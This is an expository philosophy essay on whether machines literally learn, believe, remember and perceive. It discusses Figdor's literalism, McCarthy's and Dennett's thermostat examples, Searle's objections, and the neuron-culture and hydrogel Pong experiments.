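# Whether Machines Can Literally Learn, Remember, Believe and Perceive

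## What it would mean for a machine to learn or believe literally

Whether machines can literally learn, remember, believe and perceive is a question in the philosophy of mind, and partly a question about language. Engineers, scientists and ordinary users often say things like "the phone learns its owner's face" or "the chatbot thinks the meeting is on Thursday." Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are true of machines in the way they are true of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the idea that a machine might reason to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described reasoning as a kind of calculation that systems of various physical types could perform. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a digital computer could answer questions well enough to pass for a human being. Whether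 machines are conscious is a separate question, which matters here only if learning or believing requires consciousness, as some philosophers hold.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a navigation program plans routes for delivery drivers. The city publishes a notice that a bridge is closed. The program downloads the notice, marks that stretch of road as blocked, and from then on sends drivers over the next bridge downstream. An engineer says, "The program learned that the bridge is closed."

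This remark can be interpreted in four ways, which García Rodríguez (2020) arranges as answers to a chain of questions in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, a review of a book by the philosopher Carrie Figdor. Figdor's examples are living things, such as fruit flies, plants and neurons, but the questions also apply to machines.

One view is that the remark is meaningless, and so neither true nor false, because the engineer has broken the rules for using "learn" and nobody has supplied new ones. García Rodríguez attributes this view to Bennett and Hacker, who raise the same objection when neuroscientists say that neurons know or decide things.

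The remark could also be a metaphor. In that case, the engineer uses "learned" to point out a likeness between the program and a person who reads the notice, and the sentence is not literally true, just as an old car is not literally thirsty.

On the technical reading the sentence is true, but "learned" has a new, defined meaning, perhaps "updated a stored value in response to an input", so it names a different property than it does in people. Physicists redefined "work" in the same way, so in their sense a porter who holds a heavy trunk still for an hour does no work. Coining a new word would avoid the confusion. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor opposes doing this for psychological words because separate words would hide continuities between human and non-human cases.

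Finally, the engineer may be using "learned" literally, in a sense it already has for people and animals. A literal sentence can still be false. "The mayor is in Paris" is literal whether or not the mayor is there, so taking the engineer literally doesn't settle whether the program learned. In *1. The Problem*, Figdor defends literalism, the view that scientists' new uses of psychological verbs are literal and refer to the same capacities as in humans. She counts technical uses as literal too, but with a changed reference, and in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* she treats the technical view as the strongest competitor to her own. But someone who asks whether a program *literally* learned usually wants to know whether it did what people do, and on the technical reading it did not.

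A program also doesn't have to resemble a person in every respect to literally learn or believe. García Rodríguez suggests that mental capacities may not share an essence in the way that all gold shares an atomic structure. Things might count as cognitive because each has some features from an open-ended list, with humans as typical members and others as less typical ones.

### Tests for literal use

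If an engineer says that a program learned something, the simplest way to test whether she means it literally is to ask her whether the program really learned it. If she says that of course it didn't, and that a value in a table changed, she was speaking metaphorically or going along with a useful pretence. (In a similar pretence, people who say that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want his pancakes use "thinks" in its ordinary sense but suppose that nobody has the thought.) If she answers with a definition of "learn", she had a technical sense in mind. If she stands by the sentence, she meant it literally.

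Many people would probably back down if asked whether they meant literally that a robot believes something. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes the long-standing claim that a person may attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has any. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers about today's robots in a pilot survey. Of these, 71.2% chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24.2% said that they did not know, and three people said that robots have them. The sample was small and the questions were general, so the figures show little more than a leaning. Even a larger survey would show only what speakers think they mean, and speakers can be wrong about the machine. Those who denied that robots have thoughts mostly said that robots follow programs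 and lack biology or consciousness. Philosophers dispute whether a machine needs either biology or consciousness to learn, for example, that a bridge is closed.

Another test, from linguistics, applies one verb to a person and a machine together: "She and the program both learned that the bridge is closed." If "learned" had a different sense for each, the sentence should sound like a bad joke, as does "The ball is spherical and took place at noon", an example from Liebesman and Magidor's *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* (2022). The sentence about the program sounds unremarkable. That is some evidence for a shared sense, but it is weak, because words with two *related* senses often pass the test. We can say that a man and the food he cooks are both healthy, though food is not healthy in the way that he is. A human sense and a machine sense of "learn" would surely be related too.

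Liebesman and Magidor think that such examples undermine the test less than they seem to. They argue that in "The book on the shelf is a bestseller", "book" may refer to the text both times, since a text can be on a shelf. The sentence then doesn't require two senses of "book", so it is no evidence about whether the test works. They concede that this makes the test harder to run, since one needs independent grounds for thinking that a sentence requires both senses. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, points out that a sentence can also sound odd for reasons unrelated to double meaning, and lists "know", "belief" and "remember" among the words that some theorists think have several senses. Even proof that a word has two senses would leave open how deep the difference between them is. Liu observes that "fruit" and "vegetable" are different words but match no neat division in nature.

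The most informative test is whether the usual consequences of learning or believing follow. When a driver learns that the bridge is closed, it normally follows that the bridge is closed and that she did not know this before. She will say so if asked, work out that the bus cannot cross either, and be surprised to see a lorry driving over it. The navigation program avoids the bridge when it plans a route, but it draws no conclusion about the bus, and nothing in it corresponds to surprise. Unlike the other two tests, this one bears on whether the sentence is true as well as on what it means. But some of the usual consequences can be missing in people too. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong might never have said so. One missing consequence therefore proves little, and a verdict depends on which consequences are essential to learning or believing and which only tend to accompany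 them.

### What the four words mean

Belief comes first because learning, remembering and perceiving depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. She need not be thinking about it. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, but they rarely think about it. What she takes to be the case, such as that the bridge is closed, is the *content* of the belief. Different attitudes can have the same content, as when one driver believes that the bridge is closed and another fears or doubts that it is.

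Outputting a sentence requires much less than believing it. A loudspeaker by the road can play "the bridge is closed" all day without believing anything. Its words mean something only because people use them as signs, which philosophers call derived meaning. A driver's belief that the bridge is closed seems to have its meaning by itself, which they call original meaning. People can also assert things they don't believe, as they do when they lie. In lecture slides on the philosophy of AI, Vogt describes a machine that Bernard Williams imagined in 1973. It produces assertions by answering questions, but it cannot be insincere, and Williams allowed it only a lesser kind of belief.

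Learning a fact means acquiring a belief, as when someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. People also learn skills, such as riding a bicycle, which are hard to see as collections of beliefs. Both kinds of learning involve more than change. A bridge that sags under forty years of traffic has changed, but it has gained no information or skill.

Similarly, remembering involves more than storing information. The reader who learned the fact about snails recalls it some days later when she sees a film about molluscs. A notebook can hold the same sentence, but somebody has to look it up. Psychologists also recognise memory without conscious recollection. For example, a person who has forgotten a list of word pairs may relearn it faster than someone who has never seen it.

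A sensor under the road detects lorries in the sense that its state changes when one passes over it. A person who sees a lorry takes a particular object to have certain features, may be mistaken about them, and can use what she sees to form beliefs and decide what to do. There is disagreement about how much of this is strictly necessary for perception.

### Accounts of having a mental state

Philosophers have several general accounts of what puts a creature in a mental state, and they would put different questions to an engineer.

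Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. Similarly, what makes something a hard drive is what it does for the computer, and one can build hard drives from different materials on different principles. The role of a belief includes being caused by perception in good conditions, combining with desires to produce intentions, and leading to sincere assertion. A functionalist would ask how much of this role the program's "blocked" mark plays. It plays some of it, since a report causes the mark, and the mark combines with a destination to change the route.

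Interpretivists hold that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this view, adds that the pattern in the behaviour must be hard to capture by other means, such as knowledge of how the system was designed. If we assume that a neighbour expects a hurricane, for example, we can easily make sense of her boarding up her windows, buying tinned food and telephoning her relatives. A short description of the navigation program's design predicts everything it does, so attributing beliefs to it adds little.

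According to the dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Any internal structure will do if it produces those dispositions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is just to be disposed to behave, think and feel as extraverts do. Because he counts feelings among the dispositions, a machine with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of believing. For practical purposes he proposes a technical term, "belief" with an asterisk, that covers only the behavioural dispositions. A language model would qualify if it consistently gave a piece of information when asked, used it where it was relevant to other answers, rarely contradicted it, and held to it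 until new evidence came in. He also predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk and that the extended use will come to seem literal. If he is right, the sentence "the machine believes it" could become literally true because the meaning of "believes" had changed, even if the machine had not.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that carries that content and is used in reasoning and action. Storing a sentence is not enough, because the system must also be ready to use it in inference and planning. This account and the previous one differ on a chess computer whose many separate strategies nearly always lead it to bring its queen out early, although no state inside it has the content "get the queen out early". Its pattern of play is a reason to ascribe that belief on the previous account, but not on the representational account, which requires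 a stored representation. To find out whether a machine believes something, a representationalist therefore has to examine which of its internal states carry which information and what the rest of the system does with them.

On history-based accounts, a state has its content because of what it, or the mechanism producing it, was selected or trained to do. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down into deep water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. Fred Dretske, a leading defender of this approach, held that the magnets represent the direction of safe water because their function is to indicate it. He did not think the bacteria literally have full-fledged beliefs, which he thought require many such systems working together and some learning by association. An engineer would have to show that a state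 of the machine acquired the function of indicating something, and it is debatable whether a programmer's intention can confer that function.

These accounts overlap. Jerry Fodor held both that beliefs are inner representations and that they are defined by their causal role, and Dennett's view also has a functionalist form. Accounts based on a state's history fit less easily with functionalism, because two states could play the same role today but have different pasts. Eliminativists hold that the everyday notion of belief is a failed theory and that, strictly speaking, nobody believes anything. On that view, the driver has no more beliefs than the program does.

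### Programs, networks and the two questions about machines

A programmer wrote the navigation program's rule about blocked roads, but most current AI systems are neural networks, which are trained. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. "The model learned that the bridge is closed" can therefore mean either that training changed the model's weights or that a user mentioned the closure in a conversation. In the second case, the model can take the closure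 into account during that conversation, but its weights stay the same.

Whether any engineered system could literally learn or believe is a separate question from whether a particular one does. Most functionalists answer yes to the first. If a mental state is defined by its role, it can occur in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might correspond to one physical state in a human and another in a robot. Identity theorists, the traditional opponents of functionalism, hold that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. That seems to rule out beliefs in anything without a brain like ours, however well it behaves. Thellman and colleagues found that lay people also distinguish the two questions. The share who said no fell from 71.2% to 51.5% when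 the question was whether robots could *ever* have thoughts and intentions.

Answering the second question requires evidence about the particular machine, and the answer may differ from one kind of machine to another. Schwitzgebel notes that if believing required dispositions to bodily action, a robot might believe things while a model that handles only text never could. A functionalist who denies that the navigation program believes anything will do so because the program does so little with its mark, not because it runs on silicon.

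## A thermostat that believes the room is too cold

A household thermostat does even less with its information than the navigation program. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", nevertheless ascribed beliefs to one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). A great many machines already have beliefs if he meant this literally and was right. If he was wrong, we should be able to say what the thermostat lacks.

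### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree warmer. In between, it leaves the heating as it was. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribes one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold". We use the English sentence "The room is too cold" to describe one of its states, but that state need not have parts corresponding to the words.

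McCarthy considers ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but of only "modest intellectual benefit", since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so.

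Ascribing beliefs is most useful when we know little about how something works, but then it is also hard to see exactly what we are ascribing. McCarthy started with the thermostat because we can inspect its every state and response. He hoped that researchers could construct theories of belief for simple machines and later apply them to people. He also admitted that he wanted to provoke those who regarded all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy.

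McCarthy decides what a machine believes by specifying which sentences it believes in each of its possible states, then judging this assignment of beliefs as a whole. The beliefs should be largely consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly as new information arrives. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker can't prove that her solution is the only one, but unless the message is very short, two solutions almost never both work.

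The thermostat's three beliefs do fairly well by these standards. They don't conflict, they come from observation, and they lead to action that serves the goal, though the thermostat does no reasoning. A machine's complexity doesn't determine whether we can ascribe beliefs to it. McCarthy remarks that a car is more complex than a thermostat, but that it is hard to ascribe any beliefs to a car.

His better examples of usefulness are larger programs, such as those that shared one computer's time among many users. If such a program would not run a user's job, an engineer could ask whether it believed that the user had just had a turn or had used up his quota. She could often test these hypotheses while knowing little about the program's internal workings. This shortcut would still be useful if she had a complete listing of the program, because she usually can't observe the program's current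 state directly, and simulating it might take far too long.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle attacked McCarthy's claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he also argued that a man could answer questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding any Chinese. Searle thinks we speak metaphorically when we say a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. He argues that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms that apply to us. But McCarthy did not seem to be speaking metaphorically. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a story by Searle in which he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy listed the three beliefs.

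Searle openly asserts his main point without argument. He says the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that thermostats lack beliefs, and theories do sometimes overturn classifications that had seemed clear, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish.

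Searle's better argument is that a science of the mind ought to explain how minds differ from everything else. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our children do, then by the same reasoning the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch have them too, and the theory can no longer explain the difference. Searle adds that the difference must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise an observer could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none.

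McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where doing so best expresses what somebody knows about it, and that this is sometimes true of thermostats. A parent might, for example, tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The explanation works because the child already understands what it is to fool someone. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system even though we wouldn't need one just to deal with empty sets and sets of one thing.

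This reply excludes the light switch, but the line still seems to depend on the observer, because what best expresses a child's knowledge may not best express an engineer's. The thermostat also does badly by McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, because saying that it believes the room is too cold hardly gives us the same information as saying so of a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a jumper, shut the window or complain, and to say yes if someone asks whether she is cold, whereas we can expect a thermostat only to turn on the heating.

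Searle also says that real beliefs have a content and conditions under which they are true, and that they can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant. The candle example shows that the thermostat's state can at least fail to match the room. But nothing in the device corresponds to the difference between a firm belief and a hesitant one.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers a different answer to Searle. Dennett accepts that we have something in common with thermostats and tries to explain how we differ from them. He begins with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics. We can rely on the thing's design, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Or we can adopt what he calls the *intentional stance*: we work out which beliefs and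 desires the thing ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. The interpretivist's test for belief is whether this last strategy succeeds.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Suppose a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We can then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the stance gives us no new predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

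The thermostat is a less trivial case because it responds to its surroundings. Dennett is willing, for the sake of argument, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaces these words with letters. The device believes, say, that *A* is too *F* and that the remedy is to do *K*. If we replace the temperature sensor with a float in a water tank and the boiler with a valve, the device will regulate the water level, although nothing inside it has changed. With other attachments, it could regulate the speed of a train. Its states concerned the temperature of a room only because of what we had attached it to. In McCarthy's comparison, which Dennett endorses, the thermostat is like a cryptogram so short that it has many solutions.

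Dennett then gives the device richer connections to the world. The table lists each addition, with an example of an interpretation it makes hard to sustain.

| Equipment | What the device can now do | Interpretation that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor and one switch | Turn something on or off as one quantity changes | None: room temperature, water level and train speed all fit |
| An eye | Detect people huddling and shivering | The water level in a tank, which does not make people shiver |
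| An ear | Take in reports of how cold the room is | The spread of a fever, since feverish people also shiver in rooms that a visitor reports to be warm |
| Facts about geography | Conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December | The temperature of a cold store, which is the same in every city and season |
| Control over fuel and draughts | Buy boiler fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping | The temperature of a room with an electric heater, which needs no boiler fuel |

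These additions also make the device more complicated inside. More kinds of evidence can now put it into the state we call believing the room is cold, and that state can serve as a premise for more conclusions. If we moved the enriched device to a train, it would detect the change and enter a different state, whereas the simple one would carry on as before. With enough additions, only one interpretation of the device's states fits in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which a device starts to represent the world. Even a person's belief about a boiler is about the one in her own cellar partly because she is connected to that boiler.

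The rewiring argument shows how little content the simple thermostat's states have, but it doesn't show that a device has beliefs once only one interpretation fits. A lock may fit exactly one key, and nobody thinks it believes anything about the key. If the enriched thermostat is a better candidate for having beliefs than the lock, that must be because it can do a greater variety of things with its information.

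### What the word "believes" adds

The problem with the lectern is general, because we can invent beliefs and desires to fit anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. To ascribe beliefs and a goal to it, they specify an imaginary environment and an event that counts as success, such that the system's responses give it the best possible chance of success. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system is deterministic, there is even an interpretation in which no other behaviour would be as good, because the system "believes" that it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. That belief fits the behaviour perfectly, but only because we inferred it from the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge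 that their framework provides no way to tell which ascriptions are better than others.

One way to compare two kinds of description is by how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this for a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One kind of description gave the triangle fixed reactions to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The other gave it the goal of reaching a balloon and allowed for mistakes. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the first kind as under the second. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the second. The second kind also made the path more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system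 can pursue a goal imperfectly and still fit a description in terms of goals.

These figures depend on which reactions and goals one considers, and Orseau and colleagues call the probabilities subjective. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the reaction "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

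Saying that a single thermostat "believes" something predicts nothing about it that its wiring diagram does not. Even the candle trick follows from the diagram, since the flame warms the sensor and the heating goes off. McCarthy points out that the same three beliefs apply to thermostats with very different mechanisms, whereas a wiring diagram applies to only one design. That is an advantage, but we can get it without mentioning beliefs. "It turns the heating on when its sensor is colder than the setting" applies to the same thermostats and predicts the candle trick for all of them.

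The enriched thermostat, by contrast, can get evidence that the room is cold from its sensor, from shivering occupants, from a complaint, or from the place and date. Depending on the circumstances, it may light the boiler, order fuel or attend to a draught. A list of every pairing of evidence and response would have twelve entries, and each new kind of evidence would add three more. If we say that the device believes the room is cold and wants it warm, we cover all of them. We can also predict roughly what it will do when it gets the same information in a new way.

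In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) turns this advantage into a requirement, arguing that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose that an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a certain chemical in the water. The chemical explains all the episodes, so we have no reason to say that the animal thinks it can get food. If it instead responded to many different stimuli in many ways, the episodes might have nothing in common except that each time it did something likely to get it food. An ordinary thermostat is like the animal that responds only to the chemical.

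It might seem that only the usefulness of the word "believes" comes in degrees, not belief itself. The word's usefulness varies from speaker to speaker, since the child with the candle gains something from it that a heating engineer does not. But if belief varied in the same way, a sufficiently clever observer could make our own beliefs disappear. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without supposing that anyone believes anything. When a broker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers. Dennett argues that they would still miss something objective if they did not see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

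Such patterns exist whether or not anyone needs them to make a prediction, and some systems show them more fully than others. So on Dennett's account, belief itself comes in degrees, and the thermostat is a minimal case. Bennett agrees that the justification for ascribing beliefs comes in degrees, but he adds that some things have too little to count as believers at all. He seems right about the thermostat, since a simpler description captures the whole pattern in its behaviour.

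The remaining condition is that ascribing a belief must help us predict what simpler descriptions miss, including patterns we would miss if we predicted each movement separately. The thermostat fails this condition, so "The thermostat believes that the room is too cold" is a convenient way of talking and not literally true. The telephone and the light switch fail too, so we can keep the distinction that Searle feared losing. Searle would deny that meeting the condition is enough for belief. He holds that mental states depend on the causal powers of the brain, or on equivalent powers in some other material, and a thermostat could gain all the sensors and skills Dennett describes without gaining those powers.

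## Brain cells and a gel that play Pong

If Searle is right that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, a machine made partly of brain cells should be more likely to have a mind than any thermostat. Researchers in Melbourne built such a machine and had it play Pong, the 1970s video game in which a paddle returns a bouncing ball. A team in Reading later had a water-filled gel play the game. The cells and the gel both improved with time, and people have said that both learned. Carrie Figdor's literalism is the view that when scientists use psychological words for non-human things, those words name the same capacities as they do in people. We should be able to use this view to interpret the claims that the cells and the gel learned.

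### Neurons on a chip

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew brain cells on chips covered in tiny electrodes. Some cells came from mouse embryos, about 800,000 to a chip, and others from human stem cells. A computer ran a version of Pong with one paddle and no opponent, and signalled the ball's position to the cells through eight electrodes. The location of the pulses depended on the ball's height, and their rate, between 4 and 40 a second, depended on its distance from the paddle. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

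Nothing so far gives the cells a reason to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues tried to supply one using the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the cells got four seconds of irregular stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. If the theory is right, the cultures should come to avoid misses.

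In 239 of the first experiment's 399 sessions, a culture played the game. The rest were controls, which used chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the ball, or simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. The average number of hits before a miss rose significantly only when a culture was playing. The human cells started worse than the empty chips but finished better than every control.

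A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures got the irregular stimulation as before. Others got a pause without stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction. For a third group, the ball bounced and play continued. All three groups received information about the ball, but only the cultures that got irregular stimulation improved over time.

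This is the best evidence that the cells learned, because it suggests that the consequences of missing made the difference. But the groups also differed in the amount and kind of stimulation they received, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge. Irregular bursts might improve performance whenever they come. Delivering the same bursts at moments unrelated to misses would test this, and Kagan and colleagues mention stimulation decoupled from the game as future work. The improvement also didn't reliably last, and cultures seemed to start from scratch in each new session.

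Most of the controversy concerned the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In a letter with thirty signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. They also defended other scientists' hostile reaction to the study as legitimate. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre was happier to say that the cells had learned, since networks in the brain also learn in this way, but described what the dishes did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

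Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word to be deflationary. They explained that in their field "beliefs" are probability distributions and "surprise" is self-information, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. An outcome with a probability of one in eight therefore has three bits of surprise, whether or not anyone expected something else. They suggested that future papers include glossaries.

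People answer this way when they have been using a word in a technical sense, but the answer doesn't apply to everything in the paper. The reply did not define "learn", and the researchers tested for learning much as one would with a rat, by checking whether performance improved and whether the improvement depended on feedback.

### Charged particles in a gel

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game environment*, replaced the neurons with a polyacrylamide hydrogel, a mesh of long molecules swollen with salty water. Charged particles called ions can move through the gel. A voltage across part of the gel makes ions migrate there and drag water with them, so that part swells. As the ions crowd together, differences in concentration and charge oppose the voltage, and eventually the ions stop arriving.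 After the voltage goes off, they spread out much more slowly than they gathered, so the next stimulation starts from an arrangement left by the previous one.

Strong and colleagues showed this by measuring the current through a second pair of electrodes nearby, since the gel conducts better where there are more ions. When they applied 20 volts, the current jumped from 0.8 to 2 milliamps, then rose slowly to 2.4 as ions gathered. It fell back to 0.8 when they switched the voltage off, and went straight to 2.4 when they switched it on again.

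For the game, the researchers divided the screen into six regions and gave each region its own pair of electrodes, which stimulated the gel whenever the ball was there. Three more pairs measured the current at the top, middle and bottom. The computer fitted a curve to these three readings and put the paddle at the curve's peak, its estimate of where the ions were most concentrated. Unlike the neurons, the gel got no special signal after a hit or a miss.

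Over 21 runs, the average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1 in about 29 minutes. The paddle's success rate rose from 50% to 60% in the middle of the screen and from 79% to 87% at the bottom, and at the top it hardly ever missed. The improvement was statistically significant, and it did not appear when Strong and colleagues disconnected the stimulating electrodes or scrambled which region each pair served. The gels began to break down after about 33 minutes.

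But the gel was already averaging 4.3 hits at the start, far more than in any of the control experiments. Most of its skill came from the wiring. The ball's position determines where ions gather, and the computer puts the paddle where ions gather, so the paddle tends to follow the ball. Because the ions drift slowly, their positions also provide a running record of where the ball has been.

In another control, Strong and colleagues rearranged the three current readings so that the computer put the paddle in the wrong place. Performance was poor at first and then got worse. They suggest this was because the paddle moved more and more precisely to the wrong positions. The control was a simulation based on recorded data, so it is not direct evidence of how a real gel would respond. Still, nothing in the mechanism they describe would correct the error. A miss sends the ball back to the centre,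 which changes where the next stimulation falls, but it doesn't make the gel any less likely to repeat what led to the miss. Strong and colleagues themselves say that the goal comes from the rule for placing the paddle.

The researchers claimed in their paper's title that the gel had memory, and left learning for future work. Strong repeated this in Physics World's *Electro-active material 'learns' to play Pong*, saying that the next step was to see whether learning was occurring. Their university's press release was nonetheless titled *"Hydrogel brain" learns to play pong* (University of Reading, 2024), and Tom's Hardware's *Simple hydrogel 'brain' demonstrated playing Pong* said that the gel "learned and improved over time". Even Hayashi, the senior author, spoke of materials that can "learn and adapt to their environment" in Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*.

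### Figdor's argument by elimination

In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) begins with sentences from scientific articles. Psychologists report that four-month-old babies prefer watching movements that resemble human walking. A neuroscientist reports that a certain kind of neuron prefers inputs at the frequency of its own oscillations. Other biologists write that plants and fruit flies decide. Figdor thinks we should take all these verbs literally unless we find a reason not to, and that "prefer" names the same capacity in the baby and the neuron. She allows that further research could show that neurons don't prefer anything. In the article she mostly argues for her reading from how verbs and our concepts of activities work. In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she also argues by elimination, rejecting the views that such sentences are nonsense, metaphor or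 technical talk.

Bennett and Hacker hold that such claims about brain cells are nonsense. As Joulia Smortchkova explains in a review of the book, they accuse neuroscientists of applying to parts of a person words that belong only to the whole person. On their view, it is the woman, not her brain or some of its cells, who decides to take the train. Figdor replies that activities don't generally follow such a rule. Planets and atoms both rotate, and physicists don't have to explain the rotation of the larger thing by something other than rotation in the smaller.

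This defeats a general ban on using one verb for wholes and parts. But some activities belong only to wholes. The woman's kidneys can't walk to the station, for example. The rotation example doesn't settle whether learning is more like rotating or walking, and Smortchkova suggests that we may have to decide case by case. The objection about parts doesn't apply to the gel, which was never part of a creature. To rule the gel out, Bennett and Hacker would need their further claim that we apply psychological words based on how human beings behave.

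Figdor's 2014 article had already given a reason to doubt the metaphor reading by comparing "rotate" with "pirouette". "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor because pirouetting is something dancers do, but the earth literally rotates. Using databases of English verbs, she argues that many psychological verbs are like "rotate". The two most common senses of "prefer", roughly "like better" and "choose", are not restricted to human beings. This is a fair objection to the view that the word itself excludes neurons. But a verb that isn't restricted to humans can still apply only to things that meet demanding conditions, and liking something seems to take more than responding to it strongly.

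In the Pong experiments, "play" is more plausibly a metaphor than "learn". According to Scientific American, the researchers converted the electrical signals sent to the cells and the cells' responses into a picture of the game. Only the people watching saw a ball. The same culture could have steered a picture of a boat, just as Dennett's simple thermostat would regulate a water tank as well as it does a room. Someone could accept all this and still hold that the cells literally learned to fire in ways that prevented irregular stimulation.

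On the technical reading, when biologists say that flies "decide", the word refers either to a pattern of behaviour alone or, in a second version, to something similar to but weaker than what people do. Figdor objects that nobody has justified this distinction without already assuming that humans set the standard. She points out that a mantis shrimp's eyesight is very different from ours, but we don't conclude that it is an inferior kind of seeing. In her 2014 article she adds that writers who give a word a new reference often mark the change, for instance with scare quotes, but that biologists typically don't.

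The Pong papers are evidence against her view. Kagan and colleagues gave "surprise" and "beliefs" explicit technical definitions. Strong and colleagues put scare quotes around "memory", "remembered" and "memorizes" in many places, though not around "memory" in their title. So we can't assume that even a peer-reviewed article uses every psychological word in the same way.

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, offers a reading that Figdor's argument by elimination seems to leave out. He argues that most of these uses just extend the words' existing senses, which may be behavioural. Gardeners who say that ferns prefer shade, for example, mean that ferns grow better there. This use isn't metaphorical and needs no new definition, so we shouldn't expect scare quotes. But it doesn't attribute to ferns the kind of preference a child has for strawberry ice cream over vanilla.

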